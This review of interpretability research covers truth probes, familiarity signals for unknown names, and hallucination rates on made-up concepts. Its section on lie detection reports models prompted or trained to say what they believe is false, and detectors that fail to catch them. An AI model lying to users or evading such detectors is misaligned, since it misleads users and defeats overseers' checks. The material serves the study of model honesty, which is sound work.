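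The probes scored above 0.5 on none of the six topics in Llama 2 7B, four in both Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann saw were due to the model rather than the probe.

But this test shows only whether the general component outweighs the polarity-dependent one at the chosen layer, and Bao and colleagues chose one layer for each model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) report in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the choice of layer matters a great deal. They trained a probe on affirmative sentences about cities at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on other affirmative sentences, but in layers 4 to 10 their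 AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0.

At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in hidden states, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied in a similar model, each explained about 33%. In later layers the general direction explained more than the polarity-dependent one, and the affirmative probe began to work on negated sentences too. Bao and colleagues tested the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B at layers 12 and 13, close to where the two directions were equal, which may be why their probes succeeded on only four topics.

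The early layers seem to register whether the city and the country belong together, with the model taking "not" into account later. Poulis and colleagues instead interpret the early layers as capturing sentence polarity, which seems less accurate. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar progression in Llama 2 13B, where the directions for city sentences and their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned.

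Even a small model can have a general truth direction. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B at layer 14. A probe trained on affirmative sentences had an AUROC of 0.981 on held-out affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction reached 0.954. The truth directions for affirmative and negated sentences had a cosine similarity of −0.415, so the polarity-dependent component was still longer than the general one at that layer. This model would have failed the test that Bao and colleagues used.

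The signal also seems to depend on what the model knows. In a separate experiment with affirmative sentences, Vicidomini found that a single direction reached an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of well-known facts, but only 0.792 on 250 pairs from a harder dataset. The model correctly completed 32% of a sample of 200 facts from the harder dataset.

No single direction works everywhere, though. Poulis and colleagues found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual sentence rotated the truth direction by almost 90 degrees. A probe trained on simple city sentences also did poorly on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. These results count against a universal truth detector, but less against the idea that models can encode falsity, since a model could encode it differently for different tasks.

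### Does the model use the direction?

Marks and Tegmark tested this with a causal intervention. They gave Llama 2 two statements about Spanish words, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, and a third to label. They added the truth direction to the hidden states at the end of the third statement if it was false, and subtracted it if it was true. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse.

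The direction was computed from averages over city sentences and their negations. In the 13-billion-parameter model, its effect was 0.85 for making false statements seem true and 0.97 for the reverse. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.81 and 0.95. A direction found by logistic regression on the same sentences had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52 in the smaller model, although it classified the Spanish statements about equally well. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much its direction affects the model's answers.

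Marks and Tegmark also extracted a direction from text that made no factual claims, using the difference between likely and unlikely endings. This direction was a poor truth detector overall, but intervening with it in the smaller model still had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, which complicates the interpretation. All the Spanish statements in this test were affirmative, and for those, truth and likelihood are almost the same. Repeating the intervention on negated statements would help separate the two.

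These findings are hard to reconcile with the strong claim that no transformer can encode falsity. Bürger and colleagues' probe works on new negated statements. Bao and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a copy that had random weights, and AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. That comparison used affirmative sentences, as did Marks and Tegmark's intervention. The evidence is good, but it comes from several experiments on different models, and none of them makes all three checks (new statements, random weights and an intervention) on negated statements.

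### True, false or neither

A direction with truth at one end and falsity at the other has no obvious place for "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", in which both names are invented. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that probes need a third category. They define the three categories by how much support a statement φ gets from K, the knowledge a model acquired in training:

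- True: P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- False: P(not φ | K) ≥ ξ
- Neither: P(φ | K) < ζ and P(not φ | K) < ξ

Here ζ and ξ are thresholds. If both are 0.8 and the model's knowledge gives "Staakess is in Marbate" and its negation 0.5 each, the statement is neither true nor false. Because "neither" describes the model's knowledge and not the world, it captures unfamiliarity better than non-existence. It also covers a claim about a real hamlet that never appeared in the training text, while the claim that Vulcan orbits the sun would probably count as false.

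Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote 22,655 affirmative and negated statements about where cities are, what medicines are used for and what words mean. Of these, 6,252 were about invented things, such as a medicine called Alostat.

Their probe, sAwMIL, examines every token in a statement instead of only the last. Training selects the tokens with the strongest signal, but only from the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". Three classifiers each separate one class (true, false or neither) from the other two, and a final step turns their scores into a probability for each class. The probe also uses conformal prediction, a calibration method that lets it return several labels, or none, when the scores don't support a single label.

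They tested it on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. For comparison, they calibrated conventional true/false probes in the same way and counted a statement as "neither" when a probe didn't give a single label. Even so, the conventional probes often confidently labelled statements about invented things as true or false. The three-way probes did much better, and sAwMIL transferred best from one subject to another.

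The comparison is somewhat uneven because the conventional probes were not trained on invented names. A simpler three-way classifier that used only the last token did about as well as sAwMIL when both were tested on that token. Much of the improvement may therefore come from training on the third category.

It is also unclear what the "neither" signal represents. Every "neither" statement pairs two invented names, so a probe could succeed by detecting unfamiliar names without assessing the claim. A harder test would use familiar names in claims that no text confirms or refutes, such as "Napoleon owned an even number of spoons".

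Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also report that the directions for "true" and "false" are not exact opposites, and conclude that models don't encode truth and falsity along a single line. This could partly result from how they trained the classifiers, because each one also had to exclude the "neither" statements, which can tilt its direction away from the line between true and false.

A model with coherent probabilities wouldn't need a third direction. If the probability of "not φ" is always 1 minus the probability of φ, and both thresholds are 0.8, then a statement counts as true if its probability is at least 0.8, false if it is at most 0.2, and neither if it is in between. The best evidence against this account is that conventional probes did not reliably put the invented statements in the middle.

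The researchers tested whether the directions affect output by shifting hidden states along them partway through a statement. They measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than the probability of a random one. The standardized effect was 0.439 for sAwMIL's "true" direction, 0.411 for the method of Bürger and colleagues and 0.155 for simple averages. They did not test the "neither" direction this way, so that signal may be present in the hidden states without affecting output.

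### Do a model's beliefs survive other information?

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) reuse these statements and the sAwMIL probe. They take the model to believe statements the probe labels "true", disbelieve those it labels "false", and suspend judgment on those it labels "neither". They then ask how well each belief holds up alongside everything else the model does not disbelieve. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but if it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile.

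For a believed statement P, they define stability as

γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

Here x ranges over all the other statements labelled "true" or "neither", and t is the lowest "true" probability among the model's beliefs. A probe estimates Pr(P | x) from the model's hidden states when the model is given a sentence of the form "Given x, P". If Pr(P | x) stays above t for nine out of ten statements x, the stability of P is 0.9.

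The study covered 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The typical model had an average stability of 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for medicines. These figures depend on which other statements are in the set. If the probe made no mistakes, about 39% of the comparison statements for cities and 59% for word meanings would be about invented things. The scores therefore partly measure how stable a belief stays after a sentence about something that doesn't exist.

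Dies and colleagues also checked whether stability predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and then challenged its answer three times, as a disagreeing user might. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence in its first answer changed more for the less stable beliefs.

The differences were small, typically one to three percentage points per challenge, and in 24 of the 36 combinations the 95% confidence interval included zero. The measure also counts increases in confidence as movement, so a high score doesn't always mean that the model gave in. This is at most modest evidence that the probe's readings relate to what models do in conversation.

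### What a probe shows about what a model asserts

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who predicts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are accurate, but the uncle doesn't believe them.

Probes also need to work on text that models write themselves. Bürger and colleagues tested the probe from *Truth is Universal* on Llama 3 8B in 52 role-play scenarios, half of which gave the model a reason to lie. In one, an estate agent had to sell a house with hidden termites. The probe correctly classified 95% of the clear lies and clear truthful replies. The later conference slides give 93.8%.

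Later tests were less encouraging. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger, collected 8,916 replies from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight existing probes they tried failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character.

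In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. Every detector based on hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models merely prompted to lie. A judge that read the models' written reasoning reached 82% balanced accuracy, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to confirm the hidden beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

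A model may produce a false sentence even if it encodes that the sentence is false. Azaria and Mitchell give three reasons. The model may sample an unlikely word that makes the sentence false. A sentence may have many true endings, each with a small probability, and one false ending that is more likely than any of them. And because a model writes one word at a time, an early word can leave it without a good way to continue.

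They illustrate the last problem with Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco. A model wrote that the town was in "the republic of", a common phrase in descriptions of African countries. Morocco is a kingdom, so the sentence could no longer end correctly, and the model finished it with "Niger". Most of the probes described here read the hidden state at the end of a complete statement, so any signal would come only after the model had named the wrong country.

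## Can a model tell that a name refers to nothing?

A signal that appears only at the end of a false sentence comes too late to prevent it. When a user asks about a made-up composer, the name is in the question, so a signal about the name could appear before the model writes anything. Researchers have found such early signals in several models, and altering them changes whether the model answers. But a model may produce the same signal for any name it hasn't learned about, even if the name refers to something real.

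### Latents that respond to unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for these signals in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and tested the model on facts about each one. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the names in between.

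They then used sparse autoencoders to split the hidden state at the last token of each name into latents, and gave each latent a separation score:

separation score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

For example, a latent that is active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones scores 0.75, the first rate minus the second. For latents that respond to known names, the unknown rate is subtracted from the known rate. To find a general signal, the researchers chose the latent with the highest minimum score across the four types of name. The best latents were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", and another on the correct versions of these names.

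Ferrando and colleagues next changed the latents in the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model. The unchanged model declined some of 100 questions about unknown names. When they increased the "unknown" latent, it declined almost all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they increased the "known" latent, it declined slightly less often and invented facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to describe.

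These changes were about twice the length of the hidden state, so they don't show that the latents have this much influence in normal use. A version of the model that could no longer write anything along the "unknown" direction declined far less often, which is better evidence that the model normally uses this direction when it declines. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

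The latents seem to act on the attention heads that retrieve facts. In Gemma 2, early heads gather the parts of a name into the state at its last token. Later heads extract facts from that state and move them to the position where the answer begins. These later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Increasing the "unknown" latent reduced their attention even to a known name, and increasing the "known" latent raised it. For Wilson Brown, the heads would then be reading from a state that contains no facts about such a player.

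The model could do all of this without detecting non-existence. The players, films, cities and songs in Wikidata are real, so the researchers chose the "unknown" latent for its response to real things that the model knew little about. Latents of this type were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. If a latent responds to both real new songs and "Turquoise Submarine", it probably signals unfamiliarity.

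### Declining unless the name is familiar

In March 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. Its researchers traced what happened when they asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. Claude didn't recognize the name and replied that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

The researchers attributed this reply to a group of "can't answer" features, which are learned components much like sparse autoencoder latents. The chat format alone seems to activate these features. They are strengthened by "unfamiliar name" features, which also seem to be active for any name unless something suppresses them. "Michael Jordan" activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude replies "Basketball". Claude declines to answer about Batkin because nothing has suppressed the "can't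 answer" features, so it doesn't have to detect anything special about the name.

Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, Claude named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, Claude sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

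A partly familiar name can switch off the default refusal even when the model doesn't know the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though less so than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, Claude declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Recognizing Karpathy's name seems to have been enough to switch off the refusal, and a well-known paper in his field was then a plausible guess.

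To avoid this error, the model would need a signal about the question as a whole. In 2023, Slobodkin and colleagues found that hidden states encode whether a question is answerable before the model begins its reply. Their questions came with a passage that might not contain the answer, so the finding applies more directly to the lease with no clause about pets than to Karpathy. Ferrando and colleagues found a latent that, just before the answer, distinguished correct answers from errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this latent was active on phrases such as "remains under investigation", which fits a fact the model can't supply but has no particular connection with things that don't exist.

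### Obscure names and invented ones

One way to separate non-existence from unfamiliarity is to compare invented names with real ones that are just as unfamiliar. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) makes this comparison in four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model. The test had 42 famous names, 42 obscure real names and 42 invented names for each of four subjects (athletes, cities, writers and musicians). Brzezinka asked the model in Polish who or what each name was, and measured its activity at the last token of the prompt.

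The main measures describe how concentrated the activity is among the neurons of an MLP layer. If neuron i has activity aᵢ, its share of the total is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / (a₁² + a₂² + …)

and the concentration is the sum of the squared shares, p₁² + p₂² + …. If one neuron accounts for all the activity, the concentration is 1. If four neurons share it equally, it is 1/4. A second measure uses the entropy of the same shares.

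The table gives the AUROC for athletes' names in each model, using the better of the two measures at its best layer. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Famous vs invented | Famous vs obscure | Obscure vs invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 11 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

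The models separated famous athletes from obscure real ones about as well as from invented ones, so the signal mainly reflects familiarity. Picking the best layer also inflates the scores in the last column. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels on the famous and invented names and repeated the search for the best layer, 5% of the shuffles scored above roughly 0.7.

A trained probe did better at separating obscure names from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91. It may have picked up a faint signal of whether the named thing exists, but there are simpler explanations. The invented names may look slightly less natural, or the models may have seen some of the obscure ones a few times.

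Like Claude with Karpathy, these models could also recognize a name without being able to answer questions about it reliably. The smallest model separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but it didn't answer correctly on all five attempts for any of the 42 famous athletes. The largest did so for 19. The grading was harsh and counted some cut-off answers as wrong, but under a more lenient standard the smallest model still met it for only six.

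*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) extended the test to twelve models, using 1,200 real names at ten levels of popularity and 240 invented ones. In the largest model of each of four families, a probe separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. A classifier that used only the letters in the names reached 0.79, so spelling may account for much of the probe's success.

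Of the model families, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 show the most suggestive evidence of an existence signal. Their probe scores separated real names from invented ones but hardly rose with popularity (the correlation was at most 0.11, compared with 0.57 for the largest Bielik model). An existence signal should behave like this, since an obscure writer exists just as much as a famous one, but so should a signal for how natural a name looks. A fairer test would need invented names that look at least as natural as the real ones.

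Nothing in the models' replies suggests that they distinguish obscure athletes from invented ones. Gemma 4 12B, the only one that regularly declined to answer, declined for 24% of famous athletes, 81% of obscure ones and 64% of invented ones. With only 42 names in each group, the gap between 81% and 64% could be due to chance, but a model that detected non-existence should have declined more often for the invented athletes than for the obscure ones.

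Brzezinka also changed these replies by shifting Gemma's hidden states. Shifting them toward "unfamiliar" made Gemma decline to answer about every famous athlete. Shifting them toward "familiar" cut its refusals for obscure and invented athletes combined from 73% to zero, and it wrote fluent biographies instead. Random shifts of the same size produced broken text. But the direction of the shift came from comparing famous names with a pool of obscure and invented ones, so the experiment couldn't show whether Gemma treats invented names differently from obscure ones.

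### Famous things that do not exist

The name of the planet Vulcan is familiar but refers to nothing, which is the opposite of the problem posed by a real but obscure hamlet. A good test would include both familiar and unfamiliar names, with some of each referring to real things and some to nothing.

| | Familiar name | Unfamiliar name |
|---|---|---|
| Exists | Neptune | A hamlet missing from the training text |
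| Does not exist | Vulcan | A name invented for the test |

A signal for familiarity would group Vulcan with Neptune, while a signal for existence would group it with the invented name. Brzezinka's experiments did not include any familiar name that, like Vulcan, refers to nothing.

In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) tested models on the names of real things, famous fictional names such as Hogwarts and Sherlock Holmes, and invented names such as Tavoxidine, a supposed drug. They gave models prompts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. The table shows the average probability of "real", in percent, for 40 names of each kind.

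| Model | Real | Famous fictional | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 91 | 7 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92 | 8 | 21 |

If these models judged existence by familiarity alone, they would have called Hogwarts real. They must have learned from their training text that it is fictional. They can't have learned that about tavoxidine, so its low score must come from its unfamiliarity or from how the word looks. The models give the same answer for both names, but only their answer about Hogwarts rests on knowledge of it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) applied a version of this test to a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which also separated real things from both fictional and invented ones.

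The percentages somewhat overstate how well models tell real names from invented ones. Nutter and colleagues needed a reliable test for another purpose, so they kept only wordings that separated the two by more than 50 percentage points, and dropped five names that Llama misjudged.

Among the rejected wordings, the choice between "exists" and "does not exist" gave a gap of only 13 points between real and non-real names, and the choice between "real" and "not real" gave none. The seven wordings that worked all used a word such as "fictional", "imaginary" or "made up" instead of "not". The failure may lie partly in the scoring, and not only in the models' ability to deny that something exists. The scoring averages over the tokens of each completion, which favours "does not exist" because its last words are easy to predict from its first.

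Nutter and colleagues also trained truth probes on unrelated facts, such as translations and the locations of cities, and applied them to statements about existence. The probes separated real things from the other two kinds with an AUROC of 0.84 in both models. A perfect truth detector would have scored only about 0.87 if all four test statements counted equally, because two of them were about whether something exists "in reality, in fiction, or in legend", and fictional things such as Hogwarts also do. The truth direction therefore seems to cover claims about existence too.

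These judgments are easy to disturb. After the researchers further trained Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents about an invented AI company and its assistant, the average probability of "real" rose from 6% to 60% for unrelated invented names and from 7% to 53% for famous fictional ones. For Harry Potter, it rose from 1% to 55%. The training is unlikely to have erased what the model had learned about Harry Potter, so it probably changed something more general about how the model answers such questions.

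A model may also recognize that something is made up but fail to use that judgment when it answers a different question. *Shared Imagination* (2024) gave models multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts, with an extra option saying that the concept does not exist. When the questions came with a paragraph about the concept, the models chose this option much less often than they identified the paragraph as fictional when asked directly.

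No published experiment seems to compare all four kinds of name in the same model. Nutter and colleagues left out obscure real things, so their test can't show whether a model would also call an obscure real village fictional. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) also distinguishes fictional names from invented ones, but it classes statements about both as neither true nor false. Fictional things are easier to recognize as non-existent than Vulcan is, because a model can associate Hogwarts with novels and films. Much of what people wrote about Vulcan reads like astronomy, so the model has to retain the fact that the astronomers were wrong.

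### When does an unfamiliar name justify a denial?

Even without a direct signal for non-existence, a model could sometimes infer from a name's unfamiliarity that it refers to nothing. This inference is more reasonable the more likely the model would be to recognize the name if it referred to something real, and Bayes' theorem quantifies this relationship.

Take some illustrative numbers. Suppose that 90% of the names users ask about belong to real things, and that a made-up name goes unrecognized 90% of the time. (The other 10% sound familiar by accident.) Suppose also that the model recognizes 60% of real things of this kind, so it fails to recognize 40%. If it doesn't recognize a name, the probability that the thing exists is

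(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.36 / 0.45 = 0.8

The thing is still 80% likely to exist, so denying that it exists would usually be wrong. If the model recognizes 99% of real things of this kind, the 0.4 becomes 0.01 and the probability that the thing exists falls to about 9%. The table shows this probability for other recognition rates, with everything else unchanged.

| Real things the model recognizes | Probability that an unrecognized thing exists |
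|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.5% | 5% |

In the first row, the model recognizes real names no more often than made-up ones, so failing to recognize a name is no evidence that it refers to nothing. Songs released after training come close to this case. With these numbers, an unrecognized name is more likely to refer to nothing than to something real only when the model recognizes over 90% of real things of that kind. For its denials to be right 95% of the time, it must recognize about 99.5% of them.

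An unfamiliar name justifies denying that something exists only when the model would almost certainly have learned the name if the thing did exist. That is a reasonable assumption for national capitals and chemical elements, but not for hamlets, lower-league athletes or local bookshops. If the model doesn't recognize the name of one of these, it should say so, and perhaps ask whether the user has misspelled it.

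The share of made-up names among the questions also matters. If half of them are made up, as they might be in a benchmark, and the model recognizes 60% of the real things, then an unrecognized thing is about 31% likely to exist. Denying its existence would be right more often than not. But ordinary users mostly ask about real things, so a model that denied the existence of everything it didn't recognize would give them many false denials.

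To apply this reasoning, a model needs an estimate of how much it knows about each kind of thing, and a familiarity signal for a single name doesn't provide one. In Brzezinka's larger test, Gemma 4 12B declined 52% to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their occupation, but only 3% of the time for cities. Brzezinka attributes the difference to caution about biographies, not to better knowledge of Polish towns.

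Recognizing a name doesn't guarantee that the thing it names exists. With the original numbers, a name the model recognizes has a 98% chance of belonging to something real, but Vulcan is an exception, so the model has to rely instead on what it has learned about the planet.

### The seahorse emoji

In 2025, GPT-5, Claude and other models insisted that there was a seahorse emoji, but the official list of emoji doesn't include one. This should be easy for models to get right, because they have seen a great deal of text about the list. Theia Vogel examined the mistake in a blog post that year. Many people also wrongly remember a seahorse emoji, so the models may have learned the mistake from them. They may also have generalized from the many other sea animals on the list. A formal proposal to add a seahorse failed in 2018.

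This is an ordinary false belief, but the way a model fails when it tries to produce the emoji is more unusual. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* reproduces an explanation it credits to Brian Huang. To output a word such as "hello", a model must build a final hidden state similar to the vector for the "hello" token in the unembedding matrix. For an emoji, this state is roughly a combination of the thing shown and the idea of an emoji. A model can combine "seahorse" and "emoji" in the same way, but no token matches the result. The unembedding matrix can only score tokens that exist, so the model outputs the nearest match, such as a fish or horse emoji.

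When a model makes up a birthplace for a non-existent composer, the falsehood is already in the hidden state. The vocabulary has every token the model needs, and the output matches what the hidden state encoded. With the seahorse emoji, a second error occurs when the hidden state is converted to a token, and the model outputs something other than what it had represented.

The second error is also easier for the model to detect. Once the model has written the wrong emoji, it processes that emoji as input when predicting the next token and can identify it as a fish. This may be why ChatGPT often responded to the question with a long string of wrong emoji and corrections. A made-up birthplace creates no such mismatch, so the model can continue the biography.

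## How often do models describe things that do not exist?

A signal that marks a name as unfamiliar protects users only if the model's reply reflects it. Researchers can check this without looking inside the model by asking about things they made up and counting how often the replies treat those things as real. Jung and Gonen did this on a large scale in *PhantomBench*, released in June 2026.

### Making up 62,411 concepts

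Jung and Gonen invented terms and names using real terms from medicine, science and law, and the real names of events, places and creative works. To make a new term, they replaced half the words of a real one, sometimes with a blend of two other words. For example, they blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". To make a new name, they joined a common pattern, such as "Methods in", to a rarer phrase, such as "Intelligent Human". They also made the "Delta Air train crash" and the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" this way.

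This gave them 109,573 candidates. They searched for each one in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents for training language models, and discarded the 31,001 that appeared there at least once. After reducing the number that followed overused patterns, they had 36,901 terms and 25,510 names, about six times as many as in the benchmark by Bang and colleagues.

The main questions asked whether a concept exists, what it means, and what date or place goes with it. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply abstained. On a sample of 120 replies, it agreed with four human judges about as well as they agreed with one another. The hallucination rate is the share of all replies that do not abstain:

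hallucination rate = (replies that do not abstain) / (all replies)

The judge counted a reply as an abstention when the model said it didn't know the term, asked for context, suggested a similar real term or openly guessed at a meaning. It also counted some replies that took the concept's existence for granted, for example by saying that it has no particular date. The hallucination rate therefore somewhat understates how often models accept that a made-up thing exists.

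### Asking whether a thing exists and asking what it is

Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about every concept. On average, they hallucinated 16.2% of the time when asked whether a concept exists and 33.4% of the time when asked what it means. The averages for questions about dates and places were 22.0% and 28.7%. Gemma 3 12B raises all four averages. Without it, the models still hallucinated less often about whether a concept exists (10.2%) than about what it means (22.8%).

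The table gives hallucination rates in percent for some of the models that Jung and Gonen tested on a sample of 1,200 made-up names.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.1 | 47.8 | 20.1 | 35.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 38.0 | 25.7 | 34.2 |
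| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.7 | 18.9 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0 | 30.8 | 14.3 | 27.7 |

GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, treated only 4.7% of the names as real when asked whether they existed, but 80.4% when asked where. So for about three quarters of the names, it must have doubted or denied that the thing existed in one reply and treated it as real in another. The model could deny existence when the question raised the possibility, so an inability to do so can't explain the difference. "Where did the Delta Air train crash happen?" presupposes that there was a crash, and the model usually answered as if there had been.

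The existence question may also be easier because people seldom ask whether something is real unless they have doubts, so the question hints that it may not be. A model could do well on these questions by leaning towards "no", without having any more information about the name.

Presupposition doesn't explain the whole pattern either. "When did X take place?" presupposes X at least as strongly as "What is X?", yet the average rate was lower for dates than for meanings. Llama 3.1 8B also did better on dates and places than on existence. Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about meaning leaves more room for a plausible answer. One of their made-up terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug, so a model can construct a meaning for the term from its parts, but the parts don't suggest a date.

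### Larger, reasoning and specialist models

Larger models did not always hallucinate less. In the Qwen 3 family, the hallucination rate for questions about where a made-up thing was fell from 33.3% with 1.7 billion parameters to 16.1% with 14 billion, but rose to 43.1% with 32 billion. Llama 3.3 70B also did much worse than Llama 3.1 8B, but the two come from different releases. The training of each release may matter more than size, because Bang and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B accepted far more made-up names than the larger Llama 3.1 405B. Newer models did not always do better either. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash on all four kinds of question in the table.

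The reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did well on existence and badly on almost everything else. Jung and Gonen did not test the same models with reasoning switched off, so something else in their training could be the cause. When GPT-OSS 20B reasoned for longer, its rate for places fell from 80.4% to 67.5%. This is weak evidence that more reasoning helps, because only about half of those replies finished within the length limit and the rate excludes the rest.

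Specialist training had mixed effects. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, hallucinated on 47% of questions about made-up medical terms, compared with 90% for the original. BioMistral, a medical version of Mistral 7B, did so on 76%, compared with 67% for the original. SaulLM, a legal version of Mistral 7B, hallucinated on 90% of questions about made-up legal terms, compared with 64% for the original. Training on more legal text may have made SaulLM better at writing plausible definitions rather than at noticing unfamiliar terms.

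### Rare concepts and cautious models

*PhantomBench* also includes real concepts for comparison. Common ones appear at least 500 times in Dolma, and rare ones at most 15 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept, the abstention rate for made-up concepts correlated more strongly with the rate for rare concepts (0.777) than with the rate for common ones (0.306).

A high correlation doesn't mean the rates are equal. If every model abstained exactly twice as often on made-up concepts as on rare ones, the correlation would be perfect. Jung and Gonen therefore also compared how models abstained, sorting the replies into five types, such as admitting uncertainty or asking for context. If pₖ and qₖ are the shares of type k for two sets of concepts, the distance between the sets is

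distance = ½ (|p₁ − q₁| + … + |p₅ − q₅|)

The distance is 0 if the mixtures are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. For the typical model, it was 0.09 between made-up and rare concepts and 0.43 between made-up and common ones. So when models abstain, they do so in much the same way for an obscure real thing as for a made-up one. We should expect this if they respond to unfamiliarity, as the research on unfamiliar-name latents suggests.

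Most models abstained more often on made-up concepts than on common ones. But the three with the lowest hallucination rates, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more than the other models on common concepts, so their low rates come partly from abstaining more often in general.

Abstaining also doesn't guarantee that the rest of a reply is true. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstaining replies and found that 23 made specific claims about related things, and that 11 of those 23 contained false or invented information. In one, Qwen 3 8B correctly said that there seemed to be no well-documented "Delta Air train crash", but then invented an incident in which a train derailment near Atlanta's airport grounded a Delta plane. The sample is small, but it suggests that a sizeable minority of apparently safe replies contain hallucinations.

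### Are the concepts really non-existent?

A concept missing from Dolma may still exist, because the collection stops in 2023 and many real things never appear in it. Jung and Gonen had Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web for 2,260 of the concepts, and it flagged 104 (4.6%) as real. They also found that 6.9% of the concepts had a variant with the same meaning in Dolma. Removing either group changed each hallucination rate by at most 1.7 percentage points, so wrongly treating some concepts as non-existent can't explain the results.

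A harder problem is that a phrase can make sense even if nobody has used it. For example, "levamisole dermatitis" would reasonably mean skin inflammation caused by levamisole. The judge should accept that meaning if the model presents it as a guess and reject it if the model presents it as an established definition, even though the definition isn't obviously false. Names of particular events and works mostly don't have this problem. Gemma 3 12B described a "Delta Air train crash" as a real event in New York, but a reader can understand the phrase without the crash having happened.

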